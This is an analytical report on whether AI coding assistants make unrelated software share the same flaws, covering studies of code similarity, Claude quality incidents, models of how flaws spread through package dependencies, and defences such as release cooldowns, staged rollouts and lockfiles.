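*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) raises the concern that if a few AI systems write most software, programs from unconnected organisations may end up with the same weaknesses. It also gives counterarguments: most organisations already rely on the same few operating systems, cloud companies and antivirus products; programmers already copy flawed code from the same websites; and an AI model may copy code less exactly than a person who pastes it.

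npm's network was already concentrated in 2018, and insecure file-server code was spreading long before chatbots began to write it. AI may therefore add to an old problem, but this evidence doesn't show how much it adds.

Standard solutions can also be safer than varied ones. Suppose 100 projects each write their own code for reading dates, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average, ten projects will have one. If all 100 instead use a single well-tested version with a 2% chance of such a flaw, the average falls to two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 are flawed at once. The shared version is better unless a failure does more than five times as much harm per project when all 100 fail together. That could be true of hospitals that send patients to one another in an emergency, but it is unlikely for restaurant websites.

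Lohn also suggests that developers could tell an assistant to vary its work, but this seems hard to do. When Nogueira and colleagues asked models for unconventional solutions, the programs failed together almost as often as before. More variety can also mean more mistakes, because each new version of the date reader is code that nobody has tested.

CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to add variety without rewriting programs. Windows Vista would scramble code so that an attack that worked on one computer would be less likely to work on the next. Scrambling makes a shared flaw harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. It would do little about the slow pattern in B, which freezes a server wherever the code is in memory.

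### Seed 42

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined whether finished work was becoming more similar. Burtch collected 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026 on Kaggle, a website where people compete to write the program that makes the best predictions from a set of data. Everyone in a contest has the same task, so differences between programs reflect the competitors' choices.

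Many of these programs use random numbers, and programmers set a starting number, called a seed, so that they can repeat a run exactly. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 91.9% by May 2026.

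The share was already rising by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT. Burtch's text gives the later rise as 0.92 points a month, but the regression table shows that the monthly rate increased by 0.92, to about 1.23. At the old rate, the share would have risen from 42% to only about 55% by May 2026.

Burtch used two measures of distance to compare whole programs. One compares the words and symbols in the code, giving more weight to less common ones. The other uses an AI model trained to place programs that do similar things close together. In a test on 25 artificial programs, the first measure grouped programs by variable names and the second by method.

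| | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average when ChatGPT appeared | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Change in the monthly trend afterwards | −0.0017 | −0.0007 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.0029 to −0.0005 | −0.0021 to +0.0006 |

The wording of competitors' solutions became roughly 9% more alike over three and a half years. This also happened among competitors who were active before ChatGPT, so newcomers alone do not explain the trend. The change in how competitors approached problems was not statistically significant, and Burtch concludes that AI tools are standardising how people express their solutions but not how they solve problems.

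That conclusion is a little too firm. The confidence interval for approach includes a decline as fast as the one in wording, so the data do not rule out convergence in approach. In contests where more of the submissions had AI-written comments, approaches were significantly closer together, although the difference was about half as large as for wording. It seems safer to conclude that approaches have converged less than wording, perhaps not at all.

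### Choices left to the model

Burtch attributes the growing similarity to the choices people leave to the assistant. A competitor may ask for a particular prediction method but not specify the random seed, the variable names or how to load the data. The assistant fills these in with its usual choices, which are much the same for everyone. Consistent with this explanation, variable names and the code for loading, handling and plotting data became more alike, while calls to prediction methods did not. But Burtch did not see the competitors' prompts, so the explanation is an inference.

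If it is right, the findings are less reassuring about software flaws than they first appear. B's maintainer asked for a package that accepts more kinds of dates and left the search pattern to the assistant. The insecure file server also came from a detail that few people would think to specify. Flaws often occur in the kind of routine code where Burtch found convergence. The names of the packages that programs load became more alike about as quickly as variable names did, which suggests that assistants may also be leading programmers to rely on fewer packages.

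Contests may also preserve more variety than ordinary work, because competitors gain by being different. A programmer who only wants a bug fixed may leave the whole approach to the agent. Burtch expects approaches to become more alike in such settings, which could become more common as agents take over larger tasks.

The same study includes a rare test of whether similar programs fail together. During a Kaggle contest, competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a hidden part, on which a program can score much worse. In 129 contests, severe drops in score across the whole field were about twice as common where the submissions were most alike, though typical drops were no larger.

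The monoculture argument predicts this pattern of ordinary results in most cases and occasional large failures. But some contests may simply have tasks that lead people both to write similar programs and to misjudge them. Very little of the variation in similarity came from changes over time, so the result provides almost no evidence about AI's effect.

### Fifty long-lived projects

In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) found no consistent rise in similarity. They chose 25 Java and 25 Python projects that had started before 2021 and showed signs of coding agent use by 2026. They compared functions, the named blocks that make up a program, in copies of each project from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Two AI models judged whether functions did similar things, and a third measure compared their wording and structure.

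Java functions added after 2021 resembled one another less than older ones did, according to the wording measure and one of the two AI models. Python functions showed no statistically significant change.

The decline in similarity among Java functions may come partly from the method. Marchezan and colleagues compared each function with its 20 closest matches. For 2021, they used every function in a project, about 20,000 on average, but for the later years they used only newly added functions, about 2,000. A pool ten times as large will usually contain closer matches, and they acknowledge this possible bias. The pools for 2024 and 2026 were similar in size, so comparing those two years is fairer. Similarity among Java functions barely changed between them. Python functions tended to become more alike in wording, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

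A more basic limitation is that the study compares functions within the same project, while correlated failure depends on similarity between projects. Suppose the travel agency, the school and the bank each have one function that reads dates and another that sends emails. If those two functions are quite different from each other, Marchezan and colleagues' method would find little similarity in any of the three programs, even if all three had the same date reader.

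The error can also go the other way. Agents often imitate the code around them, as Sun and colleagues found, which would make each project more uniform while keeping it different from other projects. The study is therefore useful evidence about whether agents fill a project with near-copies of its own code, but it can't show whether unconnected projects are becoming more alike.

### Similar code and shared flaws

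Even a good measure of similarity between projects would only roughly indicate whether they share flaws. Chinthanet and colleagues found that a security fix may change only a few lines, so a similarity score would hardly distinguish a project that had installed the fix from one that had not. Similarities can also be harmless, since 92 per cent of programmers can choose the same seed without creating a security flaw.

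Programs that look different can have the same flaw. A file server in Python and one in JavaScript share few words, but both can contain the same mistake that exposes private files. In Nogueira and colleagues' grid problem, programs based on the same basic misunderstanding even failed different tests.

A more direct method would be to run the same attacks on code from many unconnected projects, some written before assistants became common and some after. Akhoundali and colleagues' automated search for insecure file servers shows that this is possible for one flaw. Comparing programs with similar purposes would then show whether a larger share of the newer ones had the flaw, regardless of how the code looked.

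### Faults at a single provider

A fault in an assistant can affect many users at once. The simplest kind is an outage, which delays work but adds no flaws to the code. On 10 January 2026, for example, requests to one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more often than usual for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026).

A fault is more dangerous when the assistant keeps working but gives worse answers. Anthropic has described two groups of such faults, one in August and September 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*) and the other in March and April 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

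| Dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers |
| 26 August to 5 September 2025 | A separate bug worsened some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 |
| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's break |
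| 16 to 20 April 2026 | A new instruction to keep answers short made the code worse |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour of the 2025 routing fault. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Users did not have to install anything to be affected, so lockfiles and cautious updating gave no protection.

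The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes how some of Claude's answers in 2025 contained odd characters or broken code. Broken code often fails as soon as somebody runs it, so people are likely to catch it before release. In 2026, Claude Code continued to work but reasoned less, or forgot why it had made earlier changes. Programmers are more likely to miss errors of that kind.

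Both groups of faults took weeks to resolve. In 2026, each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human reviews, automated reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty change and the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

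None of these accounts traces a flaw in anyone's software to the faults. Fortune (2026) reports that cybersecurity professionals warned of potentially dangerous code and that an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering, but these are judgements about the tool's work in general. The only measured effect in Anthropic's 2026 account is a 3% drop on one test, caused by the instruction to keep answers short.

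A lower-quality assistant would probably make more mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones in every project. If the clinic's programmer and the bank's both got worse code in March 2026, one might have a slow search pattern and the other a wrong date. Many projects could therefore gain flaws at the same time without sharing one that an attacker could exploit in all of them.

Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing signed commits from March 2026, when the lower default was in force for most of the month, with those from other months. Claude Code co-signed 2,037 commits to the most-depended-on packages that March, so a moderate effect would be hard to see. If the share of flawed commits had risen from 2% to 2.5%, there would be about 51 flawed commits instead of 41, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

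## How fast would a single AI-made flaw spread?

On plausible assumptions, a flaw in a package with 10,000 downstream projects would be running in about 770 of them after a day and 2,760 after a year. The best measurement suggests that fewer projects would run the faulty code, which would lower those numbers to about 30 and 110. A repeated flaw would spread more slowly at first, but could overtake an inherited one within two weeks and keep spreading until somebody corrects the model. No published study gives these figures. They come from two simple formulas worked out here, which readers can recalculate with better inputs.

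### An inherited flaw

Suppose B has 10,000 downstream projects on the day its maintainer publishes version 1.4.3 with the slow date pattern. The number running the faulty code t days later is

affected projects = N · r · A(t).

N is the number of downstream projects, A(t) is the share that have installed the bad release by day t, and r is the share of those projects that run the faulty code.

Some projects build several times a day with no lockfile, while others wait until somebody refreshes theirs. The simplest way to allow for this is to put a share f of the projects in a quick group and the rest in a slow one:

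A(t) = f(1 − e^(−at)) + (1 − f)(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a and b are the daily rates at which quick and slow projects update. If a is 1, quick projects wait one day on average, and 63% have the release after a day. If b is 1/180, slow projects wait 180 days on average. The table uses these rates, with f = 0.4 and r = 0.3.

| Time since release | Quick projects with 1.4.3 | Slow projects with 1.4.3 | Running the faulty code |
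|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 320 | 3 | 97 |
| 1 day | 2,530 | 33 | 770 |
| 30 days | 4,000 | 920 | 1,480 |
| 1 year | 4,000 | 5,210 | 2,760 |

More than a quarter of the first year's total comes on the first day. After about a week the quick group is used up, and nearly all further growth comes from the slow group.

### Measured values for the inputs

Two attacks provide a rough check on the formula's estimates for the first few hours. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages reached at least 10% of cloud environments in about two hours. For axios, Wiz saw the malware run in 3% of affected environments in about three hours. The formula gives 3.2% after two hours and 4.7% after three, roughly in line with these figures.

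But those percentages are shares of environments, not projects. If each environment had ten projects, all equally likely to install the release, 10% of environments would mean about 1% of projects, and 3% would mean 0.3%. The 10% also covers all the packages in that attack. Early spread among projects may therefore be several times slower than the formula suggests.

The quick share f is the hardest timing input to measure. Pinckney and colleagues found that 87% of npm dependencies had version rules that could accept updates automatically. That figure is close to an upper limit for f, because a lockfile can still keep a project on an older version. The type of release also matters, since 95% of the bug-fix updates they sampled reached downstream projects automatically, compared with 87% of feature updates.

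They also describe a real bug-fix release much like B's. Version 5.2.2 of ssri, a package with 23 million weekly downloads, was meant to fix a slow search pattern but made the worst case worse. The delay now grew exponentially with the length of the input instead of with its square.

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) supports the split between quick and slow updates. Half of the organisations it covers used at least one library within a day of its release, yet the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. Even in services that teams deployed daily, the median lag was 172 days. Projects that build often evidently do not always update often, so they do not all belong in the quick group.

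Evidence for the slow rate b comes from Chinthanet and colleagues, who found that direct users of a repaired npm package took 312 days on average to adopt the repair when it was on the newest line. The median was 164 days, lower than the 216 the formula would give for the same average, because real delays are more uneven than the formula allows and a minority of projects take years. *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) reports that npm packages spent a median of 582 days with outdated dependencies, and that the longest time in its three registries was 4,495 days. The 582-day median corresponds to a b of about 1/840.

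The assumed r of 0.3 looks far too high for a flaw in one function. Mir and colleagues found a path to the faulty code in only 1.2% of the Maven releases that had a vulnerable dependency. Among the ten most widespread vulnerabilities, the share ranged from 0.04% for one in Kotlin's standard library to 3% for the one in dom4j. But r is close to 1 for a package that crashes as soon as a program loads it.

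The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 1,480 | 2,760 |
| r = 0.012 | 31 | 59 | 111 |
| f = 0.1 | 200 | 710 | 2,640 |
| f = 0.9 | 1,710 | 2,750 | 2,960 |
| a = 0.62 per day (fits 3% in three hours) | 560 | 1,480 | 2,760 |
| a = 3.45 per day (fits 10% in two hours) | 1,170 | 1,480 | 2,760 |
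| b = 1/312 per day | 760 | 1,370 | 2,440 |
| b = 1/840 per day | 760 | 1,260 | 1,830 |

The share that runs the faulty code, r, affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 25 at every date. The quick group's size and speed matter mainly on the first day, and the slow group's speed matters only after some months. N varies even more between packages. In Pinckney and colleagues' data, half of npm packages had two or fewer downstream packages, while supports-color, which checks whether a terminal can show colours, had 624,883. Anyone can look up the public part of N for a given package, but finding r takes a detailed study of the code that uses the package.

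### Two hours or five years

How long a flaw stays hidden matters far more than how quickly projects install it. Suppose the maintainer withdraws 1.4.3 and publishes a repair as soon as somebody finds the flaw, and projects adopt the repair at the same pace as they adopted the flaw. With the original inputs, the results are:

| | Found after 2 hours | Found after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Projects running the faulty code at discovery | 97 | 3,000 |
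| One week later | 1 | 1,730 |
| One year later | 0 | 240 |
| Total exposure, in project-days | 250 | 5.5 million |

One project-day is one project running the faulty code for one day. If the flaw goes undiscovered for five years, about the typical lifetime of a known npm vulnerability, there are about 30 times as many projects to repair and 22,000 times as much total exposure.

The total follows a simple rule. If T is the number of days between the bad release and the repair, then

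total exposure = N · r · T.

The update speeds f, a and b have cancelled out. A slow project is less likely to install the flaw before somebody finds it, but keeps the flaw longer if it does install it. On average, the two effects balance.

The balance depends on projects treating a repair like any other release. A prominent public warning would make them adopt it faster, and a repair available only in a new major version would slow them down. The rule is a reasonable first approximation for a silent vulnerability, which is dangerous for as long as it is present. It doesn't apply to malware that steals passwords, because one installation can do the damage in seconds.

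### A repeated flaw

For a repeated flaw, the formula counts new cases as people ask for the code in question:

new cases per week = relevant tasks per week × chance of the flaw × share merged.

Suppose people give an assistant 100,000 date-reading tasks a week, it writes the slow pattern in 2% of them, and half of the results end up in a project. That makes 1,000 new cases a week.

| Time | Inherited flaw | Repeated flaw |
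|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 770 | 140 |
| 30 days | 1,480 | 4,300 |
| 1 year | 2,760 | 52,000 |

The repeated flaw overtakes the inherited one after about nine days. The inherited flaw can affect at most 3,000 projects, because only 3,000 of B's users run the faulty code. The repeated flaw has no such limit, and cases rise at a constant rate for as long as people keep asking and the assistant keeps making the mistake.

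All three inputs are guesses. The chance of the flaw can be very low or close to 100%. For example, chatbots wrote the insecure file server in 76 of 80 attempts, while models invented a package name in only 2–3% of their answers to ordinary programming questions. No study counts how many tasks of a given kind people give AI tools each week. The share of answers that gets merged is also uncertain, because people discard some answers and correct others.

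If the vendor corrected the model after eight weeks, the 8,000 flawed programs already written would remain. If other companies' models made the same mistake, a correction by a vendor that handled 40% of the tasks would only cut new cases from 1,000 a week to 600.

The two flaws differ even more in the repair work they need than in the number of programs they affect. One new release of B can fix the inherited flaw, but after a year the repeated flaw needs 52,000 separate edits. If every owner were notified but only 14% adopted a repair, as with the insecure file server, about 45,000 programs would keep the flaw.

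### Cascade models

Researchers have built more detailed models of how trouble moves through a dependency network. Schueller and Wachs (2022), in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, simulated what happens to packages in the Rust language when one of their developers leaves. Each package has a score from 1 (working) to 0 (failed):

score = √(share of work by remaining developers × average score of its dependencies).

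Their small example has four packages. Package 1 has no dependencies, packages 2 and 4 depend on package 1, and package 3 depends on packages 2 and 4. One developer does all the work on package 1 and a quarter of the work on package 2. When that developer leaves, the calculation runs in rounds:

| Round | Package 1 | Package 2 | Package 3 | Package 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
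| 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, package 1 fails because nobody maintains it, and package 2's score drops to √0.75, or 0.87. In round 2, packages 2 and 4 fail because their only dependency has failed. Package 3's score is still based on their round 1 scores, which average 0.93, so it is √0.93, or 0.97. Package 3 fails in round 3.

On the real Rust network of January 2022, the scores settled after about 20 rounds, and ten developers accounted for 43% of the total risk. One could model a flaw the same way by setting the faulty package's score to 0. But the rounds are calculation steps that don't correspond to any length of time, so the model can estimate how far a flaw might spread but not how fast.

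Averaging the dependencies' scores also works poorly for security flaws. If one of a package's ten dependencies fails, the package's score falls only to √0.9, or about 0.95. That may be fair for maintenance problems, but an attacker needs only one flawed dependency to get in.

*Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (Niu, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) compares a strict rule, under which a package fails if any of its dependencies fails, with tolerant rules, such as one under which half of them must fail. In Bioconductor, a collection of 2,030 packages for analysing biological data, cutting a single link between two packages made 442 packages (22%) fail under the strict rule. This rule suits a missing package such as left-pad, because a program can't be rebuilt without all its parts, but it overstates the damage from a fault in one function.

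Their simulations also indicate how well anyone can know N. Tracing dependencies back from 7% of the end products revealed 90% of the packages that everything else depended on. But reliably ranking the links by how much lay downstream required 88% of the end products. A security company that sees only its own customers' systems could therefore list most of the places where a shared flaw might start, but still misjudge which flaws would spread furthest.

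*Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures*, an older paper by Challet and Lombardoni, models each link as passing on a fault with probability p. If p is 0.3, a project one link from B has a 30% chance of being affected, and a project three links away along a single chain has a 2.7% chance. This is more realistic than using the same r for every downstream project.

But Challet and Lombardoni's way of estimating p gives high values. If two packages have ten parts each, one part of the first is faulty, and each part of the second uses one randomly chosen part of the first, p is 65%. Real packages often use only a small fraction of another package's code, which is probably why Mir and colleagues found so few paths to faulty code. Challet and Lombardoni also argue that in networks with a few extremely connected packages, a bug's influence is likely to be as large as if every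 link passed it on, however small p is. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mir and colleagues' figure of 1.2%.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

Some researchers use models of infectious disease to study how software flaws spread. For example, *A strategic model of software dependency networks* uses them to count how many downstream packages a vulnerability would reach in a network of 35,473 Rust repositories. These models center on the reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes when nobody else is infected yet. If R₀ is above 1, an outbreak tends to grow.

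*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) works out R₀ for an attack on an AI company that supplies banks. It links two suppliers if they share a bank. Each infected supplier has k = 41 neighbours, infects each with probability α = 0.10 per step, and recovers with probability γ = 0.18 per step, so it stays infectious for about 5.6 steps:

R₀ = αk/γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8.

This figure is somewhat too high, because a supplier can infect the same neighbour only once. Correcting for that gives about 16, which is still far above 1.

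An ordinary coding flaw has no reproduction number in this sense, because projects don't infect each other the way people with flu do. The clinic can't give the slow date pattern to the bank. Every project gets it from the registry, and no project becomes more likely to install 1.4.3 because unrelated projects have done so. An inherited flaw therefore spreads fastest at release and then slows down, whereas an epidemic starts slowly and speeds up as the number of carriers grows. Somebody who expected an epidemic's curve would think there was still time to react when the fastest spread was already over.

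Challet and Lombardoni point out another difference, that a bug instantly affects everything that depends on it. This is true inside a running program, but a bug reaches other projects only after they install the new version.

The comparison with contagious disease works much better for worms such as Shai-Hulud, which Unit 42 describes as self-replicating, because each case can cause others. A repeated flaw is more like food poisoning from one factory, where everyone who falls ill has eaten the same product and isolating them from one another would not help.

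### The same average, larger failures

The formulas give average numbers, and a shared flaw can leave the average unchanged while making very bad days much more common. Suppose 100 clinics each have a 2% chance that their booking system will fail on a given day. The average is two failures a day, whether or not the failures have a common cause. What changes is how they cluster:

| How the failures are related | Correlation | Average per day | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all 100 |
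|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2 | 1 in 29,000 | practically none |
| One day in ten is bad for everybody | 0.046 | 2 | 1 in 15 | practically none |
| All have the same flaw and fail together | 1 | 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

In the middle row, each clinic's risk is 1% on nine days out of ten and 11% on the tenth, perhaps because attackers are trying out a common mistake. The average is still 2%. If n systems each fail with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, then

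variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 systems, a correlation of only 0.046 multiplies the variance in daily failures by about 5.5, because each system can fail together with any of 99 others. That correlation also makes a day with ten or more failures about 2,000 times as likely as under independence. With complete correlation, such days are less frequent than in the middle row, but every clinic is down when one occurs.

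The correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 in the contest-problem experiments can't be used for ρ in this formula. They were measured on programs for the same task that were already known to be partly wrong, whereas ρ here covers all the systems, including those with no flaw. Nobody has measured ρ for unconnected projects that share an assistant. For an inherited flaw, ρ also depends on what triggers the flaw. A release that crashes on loading brings down every project that installs it, while the slow pattern in B freezes only the servers that receive a string that triggers it, unless an attacker sends one to all of them on the same day.

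### Three cases

The ranges below are for a popular package with 100,000 downstream projects, and for a repeated flaw similar to the slow date pattern. The low end of each range combines the low input values, and the high end combines the high ones, so the true value is more likely to be inside the range than at either end.

| Case | Period | Affected projects |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in a popular package | 2–3 hours, until withdrawal | 150 to 10,000 |
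| Silent vulnerability in a popular package | first year | 16 to 3,000 |
| Repeated flaw | first year | 1,000 to 4 million |

For the crash, between 0.3% and 10% of projects install the release before the maintainer withdraws it, and between half and all of those fail. The share could be as low as half because a release may break only in some environments, as is-promise 2.2.0 did on recent versions of Node.js. Nearly all the affected projects update quickly, so most should have a working version again within days.

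For the silent vulnerability, between 42,000 and 99,000 projects have the faulty version installed after a year, and r ranges from 0.04% to 3%, as in Mir and colleagues' ten most widespread cases. These values of r come from Java packages and may be too low for other languages, or for flaws in functions that nearly everybody uses. If r were 30%, the upper estimate would be about 30,000 affected projects. The number of affected projects would change little over the following years, but total exposure would keep rising until somebody found the flaw.

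Assuming 10,000 to 1 million relevant tasks a week, a 1–10% chance of the flaw in each, and a merged share of 20–80%, the repeated flaw would produce between 20 and 80,000 new cases a week. The upper end is 4,000 times the lower, mostly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask for a particular piece of code. The companies could narrow the range considerably by counting such requests in their records.

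## What slows the spread, and at what cost?

Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out nearly nine in ten of the malicious releases in a set of well-documented attacks. The wait would do very little about a silent flaw like the one in B, which can stay hidden for years, and nothing about a repeated flaw, which doesn't arrive as a release. Reducing repeated flaws requires changing what assistants write or catching the mistakes before they reach a project.

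| Measure | What it changes | Flaws it affects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | Delays adoption of new releases | Inherited | Repairs may wait too |
| Staged rollout | Delays adoption for all but a first group | Inherited | The first group takes the risk |
| Lockfile | Delays adoption until somebody refreshes it | Inherited | Repairs wait too |
| Withdrawal | Stops new installations after discovery | Inherited | Builds that need the version break |
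| Proof of origin | Blocks some releases by impostors | Inherited | Can block genuine repairs |
| Registry check in the assistant | Corrects the assistant's choice of package | Inherited | Favours the newest releases |
| Scan of generated code | Removes flaws before release | Both | Some repairs add new flaws |
| Correction to the model | Stops new cases | Both | Existing code keeps the flaw |
| Label of AI authorship | May speed up the search for copies | Both | People can remove it |

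### How cooldowns work

Under a cooldown, a package manager ignores any release that has not been public for a set time. If the clinic had used a seven-day cooldown when its programmer refreshed the lockfile on 5 March, the package manager would have skipped version 1.4.3 of B, which was two days old, and kept 1.4.2. npm and PyPI already listed the upload time of every version, so developers could add the rule to package managers without waiting for changes to the registries.

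Waiting periods for updates began as a way to avoid broken builds. The update bot Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm lets authors remove a release within 72 hours, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Security concerns later made waiting periods common. Most of the dates below come from *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

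| Date | Tool | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Dependabot, GitHub's update bot | optional |
| September 2025 | pnpm and Yarn (JavaScript) | optional |
| October 2025 | Bun (JavaScript) | optional |
| December 2025 | uv (Python) | optional |
| February 2026 | npm | optional |
| April 2026 | pnpm | one day by default |
| June 2026 | Bundler (Ruby) | optional |
| July 2026 | Dependabot | three days by default |

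In October, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Rust's package manager would get an optional dependency cooldown. Java's Maven has none, but Java projects usually name exact versions, so they have less need for one.

Few projects used the option before it became a default. By the end of April 2026, Tanaka and colleagues found a cooldown in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, most often set to seven days. The default must have greatly increased that number. However, Dependabot's cooldown delays only updates the bot proposes, so a programmer who runs an install command can still get a release that is ten minutes old.

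Some cooldowns are also weaker than they look. pnpm's default cooldown allows a newer release if no older one fits the version range. The cooldown is strict only if the user sets it explicitly. *package manager trends* (2026) mentions an attack on the build tool Nx in which an old copy of pnpm ignored the setting.

### What a delay would have blocked

The most careful estimate comes from Santos-Grueiro (2026), who in *A Difference Without a Distinction* reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of npm and PyPI packages. The median release was online for 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious npm versions listed in public advisories, using the advisory date as a stand-in for the removal date.

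| Share a strict cooldown would have blocked | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 releases in 12 documented attacks | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| 4,229 npm versions with advisories | 76% | 76–83% | 83% |

The three-day figures are derived from the other figures. The first row is probably too favourable to represent all attacks, because well-documented attacks tend to involve popular packages that many people watch. The second row is probably too low, because advisories often appear after the registry has removed the release.

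Companies have published similar figures. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks from August 2025 to May 2026, each of which lasted less than a day. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents to support its three-day default. These lists overlap (axios is in all of them), so they are not fully independent evidence. All the figures come from replaying past attacks, not from comparing infections at organisations with and without a cooldown.

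The everyday inconvenience seems small. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company gate that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day. The ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of common programming tools.

### Repairs wait too

Suppose a second clinic refreshes its lockfile on 30 June, three days after B's maintainer published the repair. A seven-day cooldown would exclude the repaired version, 1.4.4, so the clinic would install the flawed 1.4.3.

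Several tools therefore make exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), and Dependabot switches off pnpm's and Yarn's own cooldowns for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay when the version in use has an advisory against it. AWS gives commands for overriding the delay on packages that a security audit has flagged.

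All of these exceptions require a published warning. In Robinson and colleagues' data, the median npm fix came out 19 days before its warning. Until the warning appears, a tool that relies on it treats the fix as an ordinary release, while attackers can already study the fix.

Hasan and colleagues found that when a Maven fix comes out before the public warning, downstream projects usually miss this head start because they adopt new releases on their routine schedule. Direct users of a repaired npm package took a median of 164 days to adopt the repair when it was on the newest release line, so waiting another seven days would add about 4%. The added delay matters most to the projects that update fastest, which are also the most exposed to bad releases.

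### Somebody else has to find the flaw

A cooldown helps only if somebody discovers the problem during the wait. Security companies scan new releases, so they can usually find malware without waiting for it to harm someone. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious component in the axios attack six minutes after the attackers published it.

Waiting to install new releases may only delay the discovery of accidental errors, though. People discovered the faulty is-promise release because it broke their programs, so if everybody had waited a week to install it, the complaints would probably have come a week later.

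A sophisticated attacker can also wait until the delay has passed, according to criticism reported by Socket. William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week, but LWN reports that he acknowledged some attackers will escape detection. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023.

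A silent error by a coding assistant will usually go unnoticed for longer than any practical delay in installing new releases. A seven-day cooldown would have protected the clinic, but only by luck, because the clinic next refreshed its lockfile in September, when the fix was available. Even with that cooldown, a project that refreshed on 12 March would have installed the flaw, which nobody found until June.

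The exposure formula from the previous section gives the same answer. If a cooldown delays the flaw and its repair equally, total exposure doesn't change. If the repair is exempt from the cooldown, a seven-day cooldown reduces exposure to a flaw that lasts five years by 0.4%. Waiting long enough to avoid most such flaws would mean using software several years old, with all the vulnerabilities people have found in it since.

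### Staged rollouts, lockfiles and withdrawal

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends a new version to a small group first and to everyone else later. Unlike a cooldown, this ensures somebody uses the new version early. Debian, a version of Linux, puts new packages in its "unstable" collection and moves them to "testing" after two to ten days. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, except those from publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI. npm and PyPI have no such stages, and a new release is available worldwide within seconds.

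The CrowdStrike outage shows how much a staged rollout can limit the damage when a flaw is obvious. If the company had started with one computer in a hundred and taken just as long to notice the flaw, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. With the slow pattern in B, the first group would probably have noticed nothing, and the rollout would have continued.

Lockfiles block repairs as firmly as they block bad releases. They therefore work well against a release withdrawn within hours, such as the malicious axios release, but on average do little to reduce total exposure to a silent flaw. Pinning only direct dependencies gives less protection than a lockfile. *Pinning Is Futile*, which simulated this on npm projects, concludes that defending against supply-chain attacks takes more than version rules within each project. A cooldown doesn't correct a lockfile that already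 contains a bad version, since npm installs whatever version the file lists, however new it is.

Withdrawing a bad release stops new installations but leaves existing copies in place, so the delay before withdrawal matters. With the inputs used earlier, about 5% of projects would have installed the release after three hours and 26% after a day. In the attacks that AWS lists, the malicious packages were available for between 30 minutes and just under a day.

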